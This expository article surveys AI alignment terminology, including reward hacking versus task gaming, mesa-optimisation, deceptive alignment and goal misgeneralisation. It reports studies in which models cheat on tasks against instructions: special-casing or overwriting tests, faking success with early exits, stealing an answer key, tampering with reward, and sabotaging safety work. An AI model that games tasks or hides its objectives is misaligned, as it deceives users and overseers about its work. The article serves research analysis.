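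A commenter called Kei defended a name that does not depend on whether the model is being trained. Suppose someone builds a set of tasks with a scoring rule for a friend, and a model gets a high score in a way the builder did not want. Kei thought it would be odd if the builder had to find out whether the friend had used the scores to train the model before naming this behaviour. Kei thought the name should also apply if nobody ever meant to use the scores for training.

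Kei's argument is a good answer to the complaint about deployment, because the model does the same thing in both cases. It does not cover Harry, who never set up a score, and Kei did not claim that it did. Kei was reluctant to use either term when nobody is running an evaluation, and said a model that edits tests without fooling the user is not gaming its specification.

Kei and Byrnes still disagree about METR's results. METR told o3 not to cheat, but it cheated anyway, breaking the specification in the prompt while getting a high score from the scoring code. Kei counts the scoring code as a specification. Byrnes does not, because the score was never a training reward and the person who wrote the prompt did not want cheating. The term "task gaming" avoids this disagreement because it requires only that the model cheat on the task. It therefore covers both METR's runs and Harry's deleted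 tests.

### A proposal for two names

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on LessWrong, proposes the terms "misspecified-reward exploitation" and "task gaming". It describes misspecified-reward exploitation as a joint property of a model, the reward function that trained it, and the true reward. Two models could give the same answer when only one had learned it from a flawed reward, and an outsider could not tell which.

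Task gaming is a behaviour that people can sometimes recognise from a prompt and an answer alone. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a haiku about nature and says the score will depend on the syllables and the number of nature-related words. The model's first line is the word "tree" five times.

| | Misspecified-reward exploitation | Task gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward function used in training | A measure that the model knows about, such as a set of tests |
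| Whose intention counts | The developer's | The user's |
| Did training optimise the model for this proxy? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| What an observer needs to know | The training reward and what the developers wanted | The task and what the model did |

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines hacking separately for models and for answers. A "hacking model" is one whose training contained a loophole and that earned more reward than a model trained on the same task without one. A "hacking sample" is an answer that earns the reward only while the loophole exists. In one experiment, the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer to a maths problem. The researchers replace it with a wrong hint and check whether the model then fails. A hacking model can still solve some problems without the loophole, so not all of its answers are hacking samples.

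### Exploiting a reward without cheating on a task

Sycophancy is the LessWrong post's main example of misspecified-reward exploitation without task gaming. Suppose a company trains a chatbot against a preference model (a reward model based on human preferences) that overrates flattery. When a user later asks whether a bad business plan is sound, the chatbot praises it. This behavior exploits a flaw in the training reward, but it isn't task gaming because the prompt contains no test to rig or score to inflate.

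Other researchers classify sycophancy differently. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list it as a form of specification gaming in deployment. Byrnes doubts that sycophancy learned from users' ratings is reward hacking at all, because he suspects that the average user likes a good deal of flattery. His objection depends on whose wishes count, and the LessWrong post's definition refers to the developer's. A developer who wanted to please users got what the reward was supposed to measure, so under that definition sycophancy is reward hacking only if the developer wanted honest advice.

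In another of the post's examples, a preference model might slightly overrate the word "genuinely", and the chatbot would then use it more often than its developers wanted. This example is easier to classify because nobody would call the result cheating, even though the training reward is flawed.

### Learning to cheat without a flawed reward

Two experiments are relevant to the opposite case, where a model games tasks even though no flawed reward taught it to. Both used fine-tuning that trains the model to imitate texts, without any reward.

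In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, each programming problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only if it contained a special case for the wrong test. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if that meant writing special cases, and it wrote them in 28% of its answers. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones. A language model judged which answers were honest, then a researcher checked its work by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed, leaving 146 answers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

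The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training texts, cheating fell. They attribute the difference to the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini had written before each answer. Half of these passages mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. Without the instruction, the model learns to think about passing tests without being told to, and this may later lead it to cheat.

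Among other models, training on the same 146 answers increased cheating in GPT-4o but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, however, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

The labels were perfect only for the final answers. Someone who had also judged the reasoning would have rejected some of the 146 examples. Several commenters asked for a version trained on the answers alone, which would test directly whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat, because it depends on deleting an instruction between writing the answers and training on them. But their experiment refutes the claim that a model trained only on honest outcomes can't become more inclined to cheat.

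For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had a language model write two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One set describes a fictional world in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other describes a world in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it, since they contain no attempts at any task. Hu and colleagues continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that made cheating tempting, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications.

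| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, an internal model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Two other internal models did not fit the pattern. One did not cheat more after the first set, and the other did not cheat less after the second. The criteria for hacking were also loose. A model could meet them by using too many superlatives in the phone review, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a well-behaved model may sometimes meet such criteria.

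They also tested a more blatant form of cheating, overwriting the function that tests the model's code. Before this test, they gave Haiku a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. Haiku tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases after training on the first set of documents, compared with 0.02% without any documents. More realistic training afterwards reduced this rate to zero or close to it. Slight increases in the milder forms of cheating remained, though some may be due to chance.

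The first document set had about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the second about 92 million. No developer would normally train a model on so much text about this one subject, so the result is limited evidence about ordinary training. But the figures in the table can't come from a flawed reward, because the fine-tuning used no reward. The LessWrong post rejects the idea that imitating text is itself a kind of reward, because every undesired behaviour would then count as exploiting a misspecified reward.

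### Cheating at chess

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked language models to beat a chess program. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, cheated. This is direct evidence of task gaming because the models cheated on a task stated in the prompt.

The study does not show how they came to do so, because Bondarenko and colleagues did not train any models or analyse anyone's training. According to Arike, their paper states that it demonstrates only specification gaming, not reward hacking. But the LessWrong post notes that the paper explains specification gaming with examples of agents that exploited a training reward. A hasty reader could therefore conclude that the chess games revealed a flaw in the rewards used to train o1-preview.

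*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted the chess game, one of METR's tasks and two scenarios about shutting a model down. Of the five models tested, o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, followed by o1-preview and then the three Claude models. We can't infer the cause from this ranking either, because OpenAI's models and Anthropic's differ in many ways besides their training rewards.

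Comparing one model before and after a stage of training is more informative. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the developer had used reinforcement learning to train the first model to reason, which produced the second. The second model gamed tasks 32% to 170% more often than the first. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

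Part of this increase may reflect ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The increase is still good evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to task gaming, but it doesn't show that the rewards were flawed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the models may have earned reward for similar cheating in training, or may have started to cheat after training on harmless reasoning.

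### A case of both

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which both senses of reward hacking apply to the same behaviour. They trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's production training. They first trained it on a mixture of 99% ordinary text and 1% invented documents describing the loopholes, to make sure it would find them. One trick is to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to have passed.

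The prompt asked for working code, so using this trick was task gaming. It was also misspecified-reward exploitation, because the test results determined the training reward. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment* reports that the model went on to do worse things, such as sabotaging safety work and cooperating with hackers. The 1% of invented documents do not seem to explain this behaviour. Although Hu and colleagues found that documents alone can change a model's behaviour, these did not make the model more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt instead.

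In a further experiment, the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. According to Particle.news, this reduced the final misalignment by roughly 75–90%, although the model still exploited the loopholes more than 99% of the time. The training reward was as flawed as before, but the stated task now permitted the shortcuts, so taking them was hardly cheating. One reading is that the wider misbehaviour came mainly from learning to cheat against instructions, and much less from the flaw in the reward.

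### Choosing a remedy

If a model games tasks because training rewarded cheating, developers can fix the training tasks. METR favours closing loopholes in the scoring code over punishing the cheating a monitor detects, because punishment also teaches a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Anthropic reported, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

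Such repairs are not enough if task gaming also has other causes. The LessWrong post suggests changing a model's disposition so that it is less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit defeat. The experiment with perfect labels suggests that developers should also pay attention to a model's reasons for a correct answer, but training a model to produce acceptable reasoning may teach it to hide unacceptable reasoning.

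Users can't change a model's training, but they can change its prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed tasks substantially less when they could decline a task they were unable to do, or when the prompt ruled out the specific exploit. Neither measure eliminated the gaming. METR had much less success with o3, but it tried only general instructions, such as not to cheat, on a single task. Differences between the models may also explain the different results.

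None of this would help much with a chatbot that flatters users because its preference model overrates flattery. Its developers would have to correct the preference model or collect better ratings.

### Models that seek reward

The distinction becomes less clear if a model works out how its developers assign reward and tries to get as much as it can. Earning reward is then a task that the model has set itself, and a flaw in the reward function is a loophole in that task. Such a model might flatter a user because it has inferred that flattery scores well. The LessWrong post concedes that this would closely resemble task gaming, although nobody stated the task in the prompt. It adds that its author knew of no model that had been observed seeking reward in this way, and it warns against adopting terms that assume models do so. Alex Turner's *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward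 Is the Optimization Target* makes the related argument that the cheating seen in 2025 is not evidence that models pursue reward.

There is now some evidence of reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they train two copies of a model on fictional documents. The first copy learns that the grader rewards one programming style while the developer prefers another, and the second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour.

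Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning progressed, while the model's preference between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, changed much less. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. The gap was 86 points in one, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, but it changed far less in the other.

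Even so, they maintain that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how it will be graded. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns reward.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe a model they deliberately trained on 80 of Anthropic's production environments with known loopholes. In simulated tests, it attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. They conclude that it seeks reward within the task at hand, and they found no sign that it does so beyond that task.

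For this model, cheating on a task and exploiting a reward differ little in practice. But Qi and colleagues created it by leaving in loopholes that Anthropic normally tries to remove, so it shows what such training can produce, not how common reward-seeking is in released models. The distinction still applies to a chatbot that has only picked up the habit of writing "genuinely", because it exploits a flawed reward without gaming any task.

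## Mesa-optimisation, inner alignment and goal misgeneralisation

A model that seeks reward has something like a goal, which no programmer wrote down. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimisation" for one way training could produce such a goal. Since 2022, other researchers have used the same word for a less worrying kind of calculation, by which a model picks up a pattern from the examples in its prompt.

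### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap does no searching itself.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A car's route planner qualifies because it compares possible routes and contains a rule for scoring them, such as travel time. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its behaviour. If one chess program searched ahead and another looked up each move in an enormous table, only the first would be an optimiser, even if both made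 identical moves.

Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible weights for a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its objective the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser and the objective it uses to choose its outputs the mesa-objective. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The mesa-optimiser is the whole trained network, and they warn against picturing a second agent hidden inside it.

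Training keeps whatever mesa-objective gives good results on the training tasks, and several objectives may do equally well there. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and earns 1 point for reaching a door. It earns the same reward whether its objective is "reach a door" or "reach something red". If the developers then move the agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the first objective still goes to the door, while an agent with the second navigates just as well but goes to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call the first agent robustly aligned and the second pseudo-aligned.

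This gives two alignment problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. OpenAI's boat-racing agent is an outer alignment failure, because the reward for hitting targets was a poor stand-in for winning the race. The maze agent that looks for red things is an inner alignment failure, because it was rewarded for reaching doors, which is what the programmers wanted. On these definitions only a mesa-optimiser can have an inner alignment problem, although later writers have distinguished inner from outer alignment in other ways.

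### Why Hubinger and colleagues were worried

"Risks from Learned Optimization" raised two concerns. First, developers might unintentionally build a powerful optimiser, which might take extreme actions to maximise its objective. Second, a correct reward function would no longer be enough for safety, since the model might have learned to pursue something else. The paper compares this with evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes and yet produced humans, who may decide not to have children. It presents the comparison as an illustration that probably would not hold up under close scrutiny.

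"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying possibility. A sufficiently capable mesa-optimiser might learn enough about the base objective to behave as if it shared that objective, while keeping a different one. Training would not correct the different objective, because the model's behaviour would already be good.

Training will produce a mesa-optimiser only if an internal search helps with the training tasks. Simple rules are enough for perfect noughts and crosses, but no manageable set of rules covers every position in chess. Hubinger and colleagues sketch the trade-off with a toy model. Let P be the total optimisation that training performs, N the number of tasks that each need their own policy, x the optimisation that the trained model performs on each task, and f(x) what it costs training to produce a model that can do this. The optimisation applied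 to each task is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each unit of internal search (x) uses up 10 units of tuning, split evenly across the tasks. With 5 tasks, a unit of search takes 2 units of tuning from each task and gives back 1, so training works best with no search. With 100 tasks, it takes only 0.1 from each task and still gives back 1, so training works best with as much search as possible.

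The model assumes that training finds the best split between tuning and search. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps and may never arrive at a search algorithm if a half-built one is useless. They also expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimisation, because such a penalty favours rules worked out in advance.

Hubinger and colleagues chose to keep their work theoretical, without an experimental demonstration, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also admitted that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which would make it hard to tell whether a given network was one.

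### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

If a prompt contains the pairs "1, 2" and "2, 4", followed by "3", a language model can continue with "6" without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation of how transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this. They found weights with which a single layer does the same calculation as one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem.

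The pairs above are enough to follow the construction. Suppose the rule is y = wx, with w unknown. Gradient descent starts from a guess, w = 0, and measures the squared error on the two examples:

L(w) = ½ × [(1w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

At w = 0 the slope of this error is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 0 to 1, and the prediction for the input 3 is 3, halfway to the correct answer.

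A transformer has attention layers, which compute a key, a value and a query for each position in the prompt. To update one position, an attention layer compares that position's query with the other positions' keys and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. In a simplified version called linear attention, the weight is just the product of query and key. Let the keys be the example inputs (1 and 2), the values be the example outputs times the step size (0.2 and 0.4), and the query be 3. The layer then computes

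0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 0.6 + 2.4 = 3

This equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent, although the layer never stores w as a separate number. More layers can perform more steps. The first layer also subtracts its own predictions for the two examples from their outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer applies the same calculation to these errors and adds 0.1 × (1 × 3) + 0.2 × (2 × 3) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Gradient descent also gives 4.5 after its second step, when w is 1.5.

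The construction proves only that such weights exist, so the 2022 paper also trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks. In some cases the trained weights matched the construction, and in others the transformers' predictions closely resembled those of models trained by gradient descent. The paper concluded that trained transformers become mesa-optimisers.

In those experiments, the training tasks were regression problems with labelled examples. Language models instead learn by predicting the next piece of text, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next element of artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each element was the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, and the model had to work out the matrix from the elements so far.

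For the construction to work here, each position has to hold both an element and its predecessor, which together form one example. The transformers learned this arrangement in training. After the first layer, the researchers could read the previous element almost perfectly from the current position. They say they follow Hubinger and colleagues' terminology, and they call the squared error on the earlier elements the mesa-objective. They limit their conclusions to the artificial sequences they studied.

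### When training reaches this solution

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, analysed the simplest case, a single layer of linear attention. Each of their sequences has its own matrix W, and each element is W times the previous one. W only rotates each coordinate, so the values never grow or shrink.

Whether the trained layer performs gradient descent depends on how the first element of each sequence is distributed. If its coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution with mean zero, such as a normal distribution, the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes a particular arrangement of the initial weights. In simulations with random initial weights, the trained layer had a similar structure and predicted with the same accuracy.

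One step may still give poor predictions. With normally distributed first elements, the layer's predictions average only a fifth of the correct value. To see why, take one coordinate that starts at x, in a long sequence. A step of size s gives the correct answer multiplied by sx², so the ideal step size is 1/x². This differs from sequence to sequence, but the layer can learn only one step size. The value with the smallest average squared error is

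s = average of x⁴ / average of x⁶ = 3σ⁴ / 15σ⁶ = 1 / (5σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation. Since x² averages σ², the factor sx² averages 1/5. If instead every sequence starts with a single non-zero coordinate of the same size c, the step size 1/c² suits them all and the predictions are correct.

Training does not lead to ordinary gradient descent if every sequence starts with the same vector of ones. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the layer instead learned something closer to preconditioned gradient descent, which also adjusts the direction of the step. So even a one-layer transformer trained to predict the next element of very simple data need not perform the calculation in the 2022 construction. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper models to do better because they can take several steps. They also list other explanations of in-context learning, such as inference about a hidden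 topic, so the experiments on artificial sequences are limited evidence about large language models.

### MesaNet, where designers build the mechanism in

The 2023 paper also proposed a "mesa-layer", which finds the best-fitting linear model outright instead of taking a step towards it. For the pairs "1, 2" and "2, 4", it would divide 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 by 1² + 2² = 5 to get w = 2, and so predict 6 for an input of 3. A small correction that keeps w from growing too large would shift the result slightly.

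Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *MesaNet*, redesigned this layer so that it could run efficiently in larger models. Its output is

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q

Here q is the query, G is the sum of the products of values and keys (the 10 in the example), H is the sum of the products of keys with themselves (the 5), and Λ is the correction. The layer can give less weight to older parts of the text. It reaches the solution by repeated approximation and can take more steps for some texts than for others. With no steps, it would be an ordinary linear attention layer.

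Von Oswald and colleagues trained language models of this kind with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters. At each size, MesaNet predicted unseen text better than a transformer and several recurrent networks built on the same basic design. Recurrent networks keep a running summary of the text. But transformers were better at recalling details from the prompt, and MesaNet needed more computation per word than the other recurrent networks.

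These results are good evidence that regression on the context helps a language model, but weaker evidence that ordinary transformers do it on their own. The 2023 paper suggested that if transformers already do this regression, a layer that does it better should improve them. But such a layer could also help by adding an ability that transformers lack.

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues used "mesa-optimiser" to stress that the mechanism had come from training and was not inherent in the model. That explanation no longer fits MesaNet, because its designers built the mechanism in. Hubinger and colleagues had described a similar system, a game-playing agent called TreeQN with a built-in search, as an optimiser by design.

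### How the two uses differ

| | Mesa-optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define it | Transformer that performs gradient descent on its prompt | MesaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it searches | Possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies | Possible settings of a small linear model | Possible settings of a small linear model |
| Where the objective comes from | Training | Training, which arrives at squared error on the context | The designers, who choose squared error |
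| Can the objective conflict with the designers' aims? | Yes, and this is the main worry | Only in the sense that fitting the context may give a bad prediction | Only in the sense that fitting the context may give a bad prediction |
| Does it act in the world? | It may | It outputs a prediction | It outputs a prediction |

In the third row, the internal objective, squared error on earlier examples, differs from the base objective, which is the error on the next element. If a user wants doubling but mistakenly writes "1, 3" and "2, 6", a model that fits the examples will continue "3" with "9", which isn't what the user wanted. But the model has no plan that a correction would disrupt, and better examples would fix the answer. The red-seeking agent in the maze would keep looking for red objects in every new maze.

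A predictor can also become part of a system that acts, for instance when a developer gives a language model tools. The regression inside it would still compare settings of a linear model, without estimating the effects of its output. A proof that a transformer performs this regression therefore adds little to the case for deceptive alignment, which requires a model that represents its own training and plans around it.

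### Does in-context gradient descent meet the 2019 definition?

On the Alignment Forum, one reader of a summary of the 2022 paper worried that others would miss what he saw as the paper's main message, that it gives strong evidence that mesa-optimisers exist in practice. Another commenter accepted that some internal optimisation occurred but thought that most worries about optimisers did not apply. An optimiser has an incentive to seek power only if its objective depends on the real-world consequences of its outputs, and squared error on a prompt does not.

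A third commenter objected that the 2019 definition doesn't mention power or consequences. It requires a search and an explicit objective, and gradient descent on squared error seemed to have both. If only power-seeking agents counted as optimisers, the training process that produces neural networks would not be an optimiser either, and the term "base optimiser" would make no sense.

In the forum's post on the 2022 paper, the commenter nostalgebraist objected that these transformers don't meet the definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. They contain a fixed calculation that equals a gradient step for squared error, but no general procedure for following the slope of a function that could be applied to a different one. Without the requirement, nostalgebraist argued, calling something an optimiser is "vacuous", since for any program we can choose a function that is highest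 when the program does what it does.

Hubinger and colleagues had made much the same point about the bottle cap, which perfectly "optimises" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The numerical example also supports nostalgebraist. The sum 0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) involves no error function and no comparison of alternatives. An equally accurate description is that it adds up the known answers, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. The argument is weaker against MesaNet, which solves an explicit fitting problem by successive approximation, although its designers chose that problem too.

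The requirement that an optimiser be retargetable has an unclear boundary. One participant who found the requirement sensible asked about a transformer that switches between three error functions depending on its prompt, and about another whose error function someone could change by editing one internal number. At some point, editing a circuit amounts to replacing it, but nobody in the exchange could say where that point is. The participant suspected that there is no sharp cutoff, as with most definitions in AI alignment.

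In a separate discussion, people disagreed about whether GPT-4 is a mesa-optimiser. One side said it is not, because it has no fixed objective and pursues whatever its prompt suggests. The other side replied that gradient descent has no fixed objective either, because it minimises whichever function a programmer passes to it, yet Hubinger and colleagues clearly treat it as an optimiser. A reading of "optimiser" strict enough to exclude GPT-4 would therefore also exclude their leading example.

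The answer was that "gradient descent" can mean two things. It can mean the general method, which takes a thing to optimise and an objective as inputs, or a particular training run, which has only the objective the programmers wrote into it. Hubinger and colleagues speak of "the" base objective and "the" mesa-objective, which makes sense only for a particular run. On this reading, a training run is an optimiser but the general method is not, and GPT-4 is one only if its objective stays the same from prompt to prompt.

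This is a fair reading of how the 2019 paper uses its terms, but the paper's definition doesn't state this requirement or say that an optimiser must be retargetable. The two requirements are compatible, although the transformer fails one because its objective cannot change and GPT-4 fails the other because its objective does. A training run meets both, because a programmer can replace its objective but the objective stays fixed during the run. Under the definition's wording alone, a transformer that performs several steps of gradient descent can reasonably count as a mesa-optimiser. It doesn't count if the features that worried Hubinger and colleagues are also required, because it has no lasting objective that might conflict with the base objective.

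### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers can study wrongly learned goals without settling what an optimiser is. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end of the level and ignored the coin.

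The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, which was what they wanted it to do. In training, however, going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so nothing in the training levels favoured the intended goal over the other. The result resembles the example of the maze with red doors, but it comes from an experiment.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) summarises a semi-formal definition by Langosco and colleagues. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its behaviour is better explained as goal-directed than as undirected, and if it earns low reward by the intended standard. The first condition separates the CoinRun agent from one that falls into every pit after the levels change. Both miss the coin, but the second has lost its ability to play.

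Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the same phenomenon as a learned model keeping its capabilities but pursuing an undesired goal. They count a model as capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. The CoinRun agent would probably qualify, since it can already get past the obstacles and would need to learn only where to go. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and lost points.

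Neither definition refers to an internal search. The CoinRun agent might plan a route to the end of the level, or it might have learned a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. It misgeneralises its goal in both cases, but it is a mesa-optimiser only if it plans. An evaluator can therefore demonstrate goal misgeneralisation by moving the coin and watching what the agent does. To show that the same agent is pseudo-aligned in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, the evaluator would have to look inside the network and find both a search and an objective. Their term that covers behaviour alone is "behavioural objective", the goal that an observer would infer from what a system does.

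Behaviour can also fit several goals. An agent that runs right might have the goal of reaching the final wall, travelling as far as possible, or reaching whatever scenery usually surrounds the coin. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the levels further, but any finite set of tests will leave some goals that fit the behaviour equally well.

### How bad is low reward?

Suppose the coin is worth 10 points, and the agent bumps into it in 60% of the altered levels on its way to the right. It averages 6 points, compared with nearly 10 in training. That may seem low compared with the best possible agent but high compared with one that presses buttons at random. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference level either, although they show a random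 policy's performance in two of their examples.

Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is what the designer can expect if events unfold in a way that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, for example, the baseline is a city that people keep improving, while the orthogonal value corresponds to something like blocks scattered at random. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

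V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the authors' small, fully worked grid-world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected value of 7 does harm, because the designer would have been better off without it, but far too little to meet the cutoff for η = 0.5, which requires the value to fall to 3.9. A robot that knocks over a vase would be in a similar position. The authors chose this scale because comparing an agent with the best possible result cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a harmful one. They also note that the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking separates better from worse but does not measure how much worse. Users of the new scale still have to decide which η to use.

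However, the proposal measures harm, and goal misgeneralisation can occur without harm. If nobody deploys the CoinRun agent, nobody collects the coin, and the baseline is 0 points. An agent that runs past every coin also earns 0, so by this standard it has done no harm, even though it pursued the wrong goal in every level.

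## How the terms map onto one another

Some authors treat these terms as connected. Wang and colleagues start from reward misspecification, which they define as a proxy reward that fails to rank answers as the true reward would. They discuss specification gaming as an example of this problem and Goodhart's law as the pattern behind it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* classes specification gaming under Goodhart's law.

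The chain holds in many cases but not all. A programmer who types a minus sign by mistake, for example, might reward a cleaning robot for making a mess. If the robot then spread dirt, it would be exploiting a misspecified reward and satisfying the letter of its objective. But Goodhart's law would not apply, because it describes a measure that stops tracking its target when it is optimised, and this reward never tracked cleanliness.

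### Specification problems as Goodhart effects

Krakovna and a co-author worked out a more detailed mapping on the Alignment Forum. They distinguish five versions of an agent's objective, which the cleaning robot can illustrate:

- The ideal specification is what the office manager wants.
- The model specification is the closest reward function to this that the designers' formalism allows, for example among rewards that depend only on camera images.
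- The design specification is the reward function the designers write down, such as one point for each minute without visible mess.
- The implementation specification is the code that actually runs.
- The revealed specification is the objective that best fits the robot's behaviour.

Each step from one version to the next can go wrong, and Krakovna and her co-author match the failures at most of these steps to a variant of Goodhart's law.

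| Gap | Typical problem | Goodhart variant |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism cannot express the goal exactly | Regressional |
| Model to design | Specification gaming, side effects | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | Tampering | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | Unsafe exploration, mesa-optimisation | None directly |

They class tampering as causal because the agent raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. In the Rocks and Diamonds test environment, an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can alter the reward function so that rocks earn reward too. Its reward then rises without it delivering more diamonds.

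Krakovna and her co-author assign the circling of OpenAI's boat-racing agent to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation leaves the range where the proxy tracks the goal. This fits the case. A player who follows the course collects points along the way, so score and progress normally go together, and circling in a lagoon is far from normal play. The regressional variant fits badly, because the boat's score was not due to luck.

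The mapping also attributes the boat's behaviour to "regime change", which is harder to accept. Manheim and Garrabrant use that term for a real change in how a system works, as opposed to a proxy that was too simple from the start. The game's rules never changed, and the targets in the lagoon had always reappeared after a hit. The boat's behaviour therefore looks more like the result of an overly simple proxy, which is the cause the mapping gives for side effects.

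Any mapping onto the four variants of Goodhart's law also depends on whose version of the variants it uses. Krakovna's mapping classes causal Goodhart effects as tampering problems. A reader who applied it to Gao and colleagues would misread them, because their causal example is a reward model that favours long answers.

Krakovna and her co-author were unsure about parts of the scheme. A badly chosen formalism might cause extremal effects as well as regressional ones, and an adversary can exploit a difference anywhere between the ideal and implementation specifications. Krakovna later wrote that few readers had suggested other ways to match the terms, which made her think such exercises were less useful than she had believed.

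### Whether the training feedback was correct

In 2022 the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI might cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted these accounts partly by technical cause, either specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation, and distinguished the two by the feedback the system received in training.

A failure is specification gaming if some of the feedback on the actual training data was bad, where good feedback rewards exactly those outputs that a competent and well-motivated AI would choose. A failure is goal misgeneralisation if the system competently pursues an unintended goal when it meets inputs unlike its training data. The boat's circling is specification gaming because it earned points during training. The CoinRun agent had received only correct rewards but ignored the coin, which is goal misgeneralisation.

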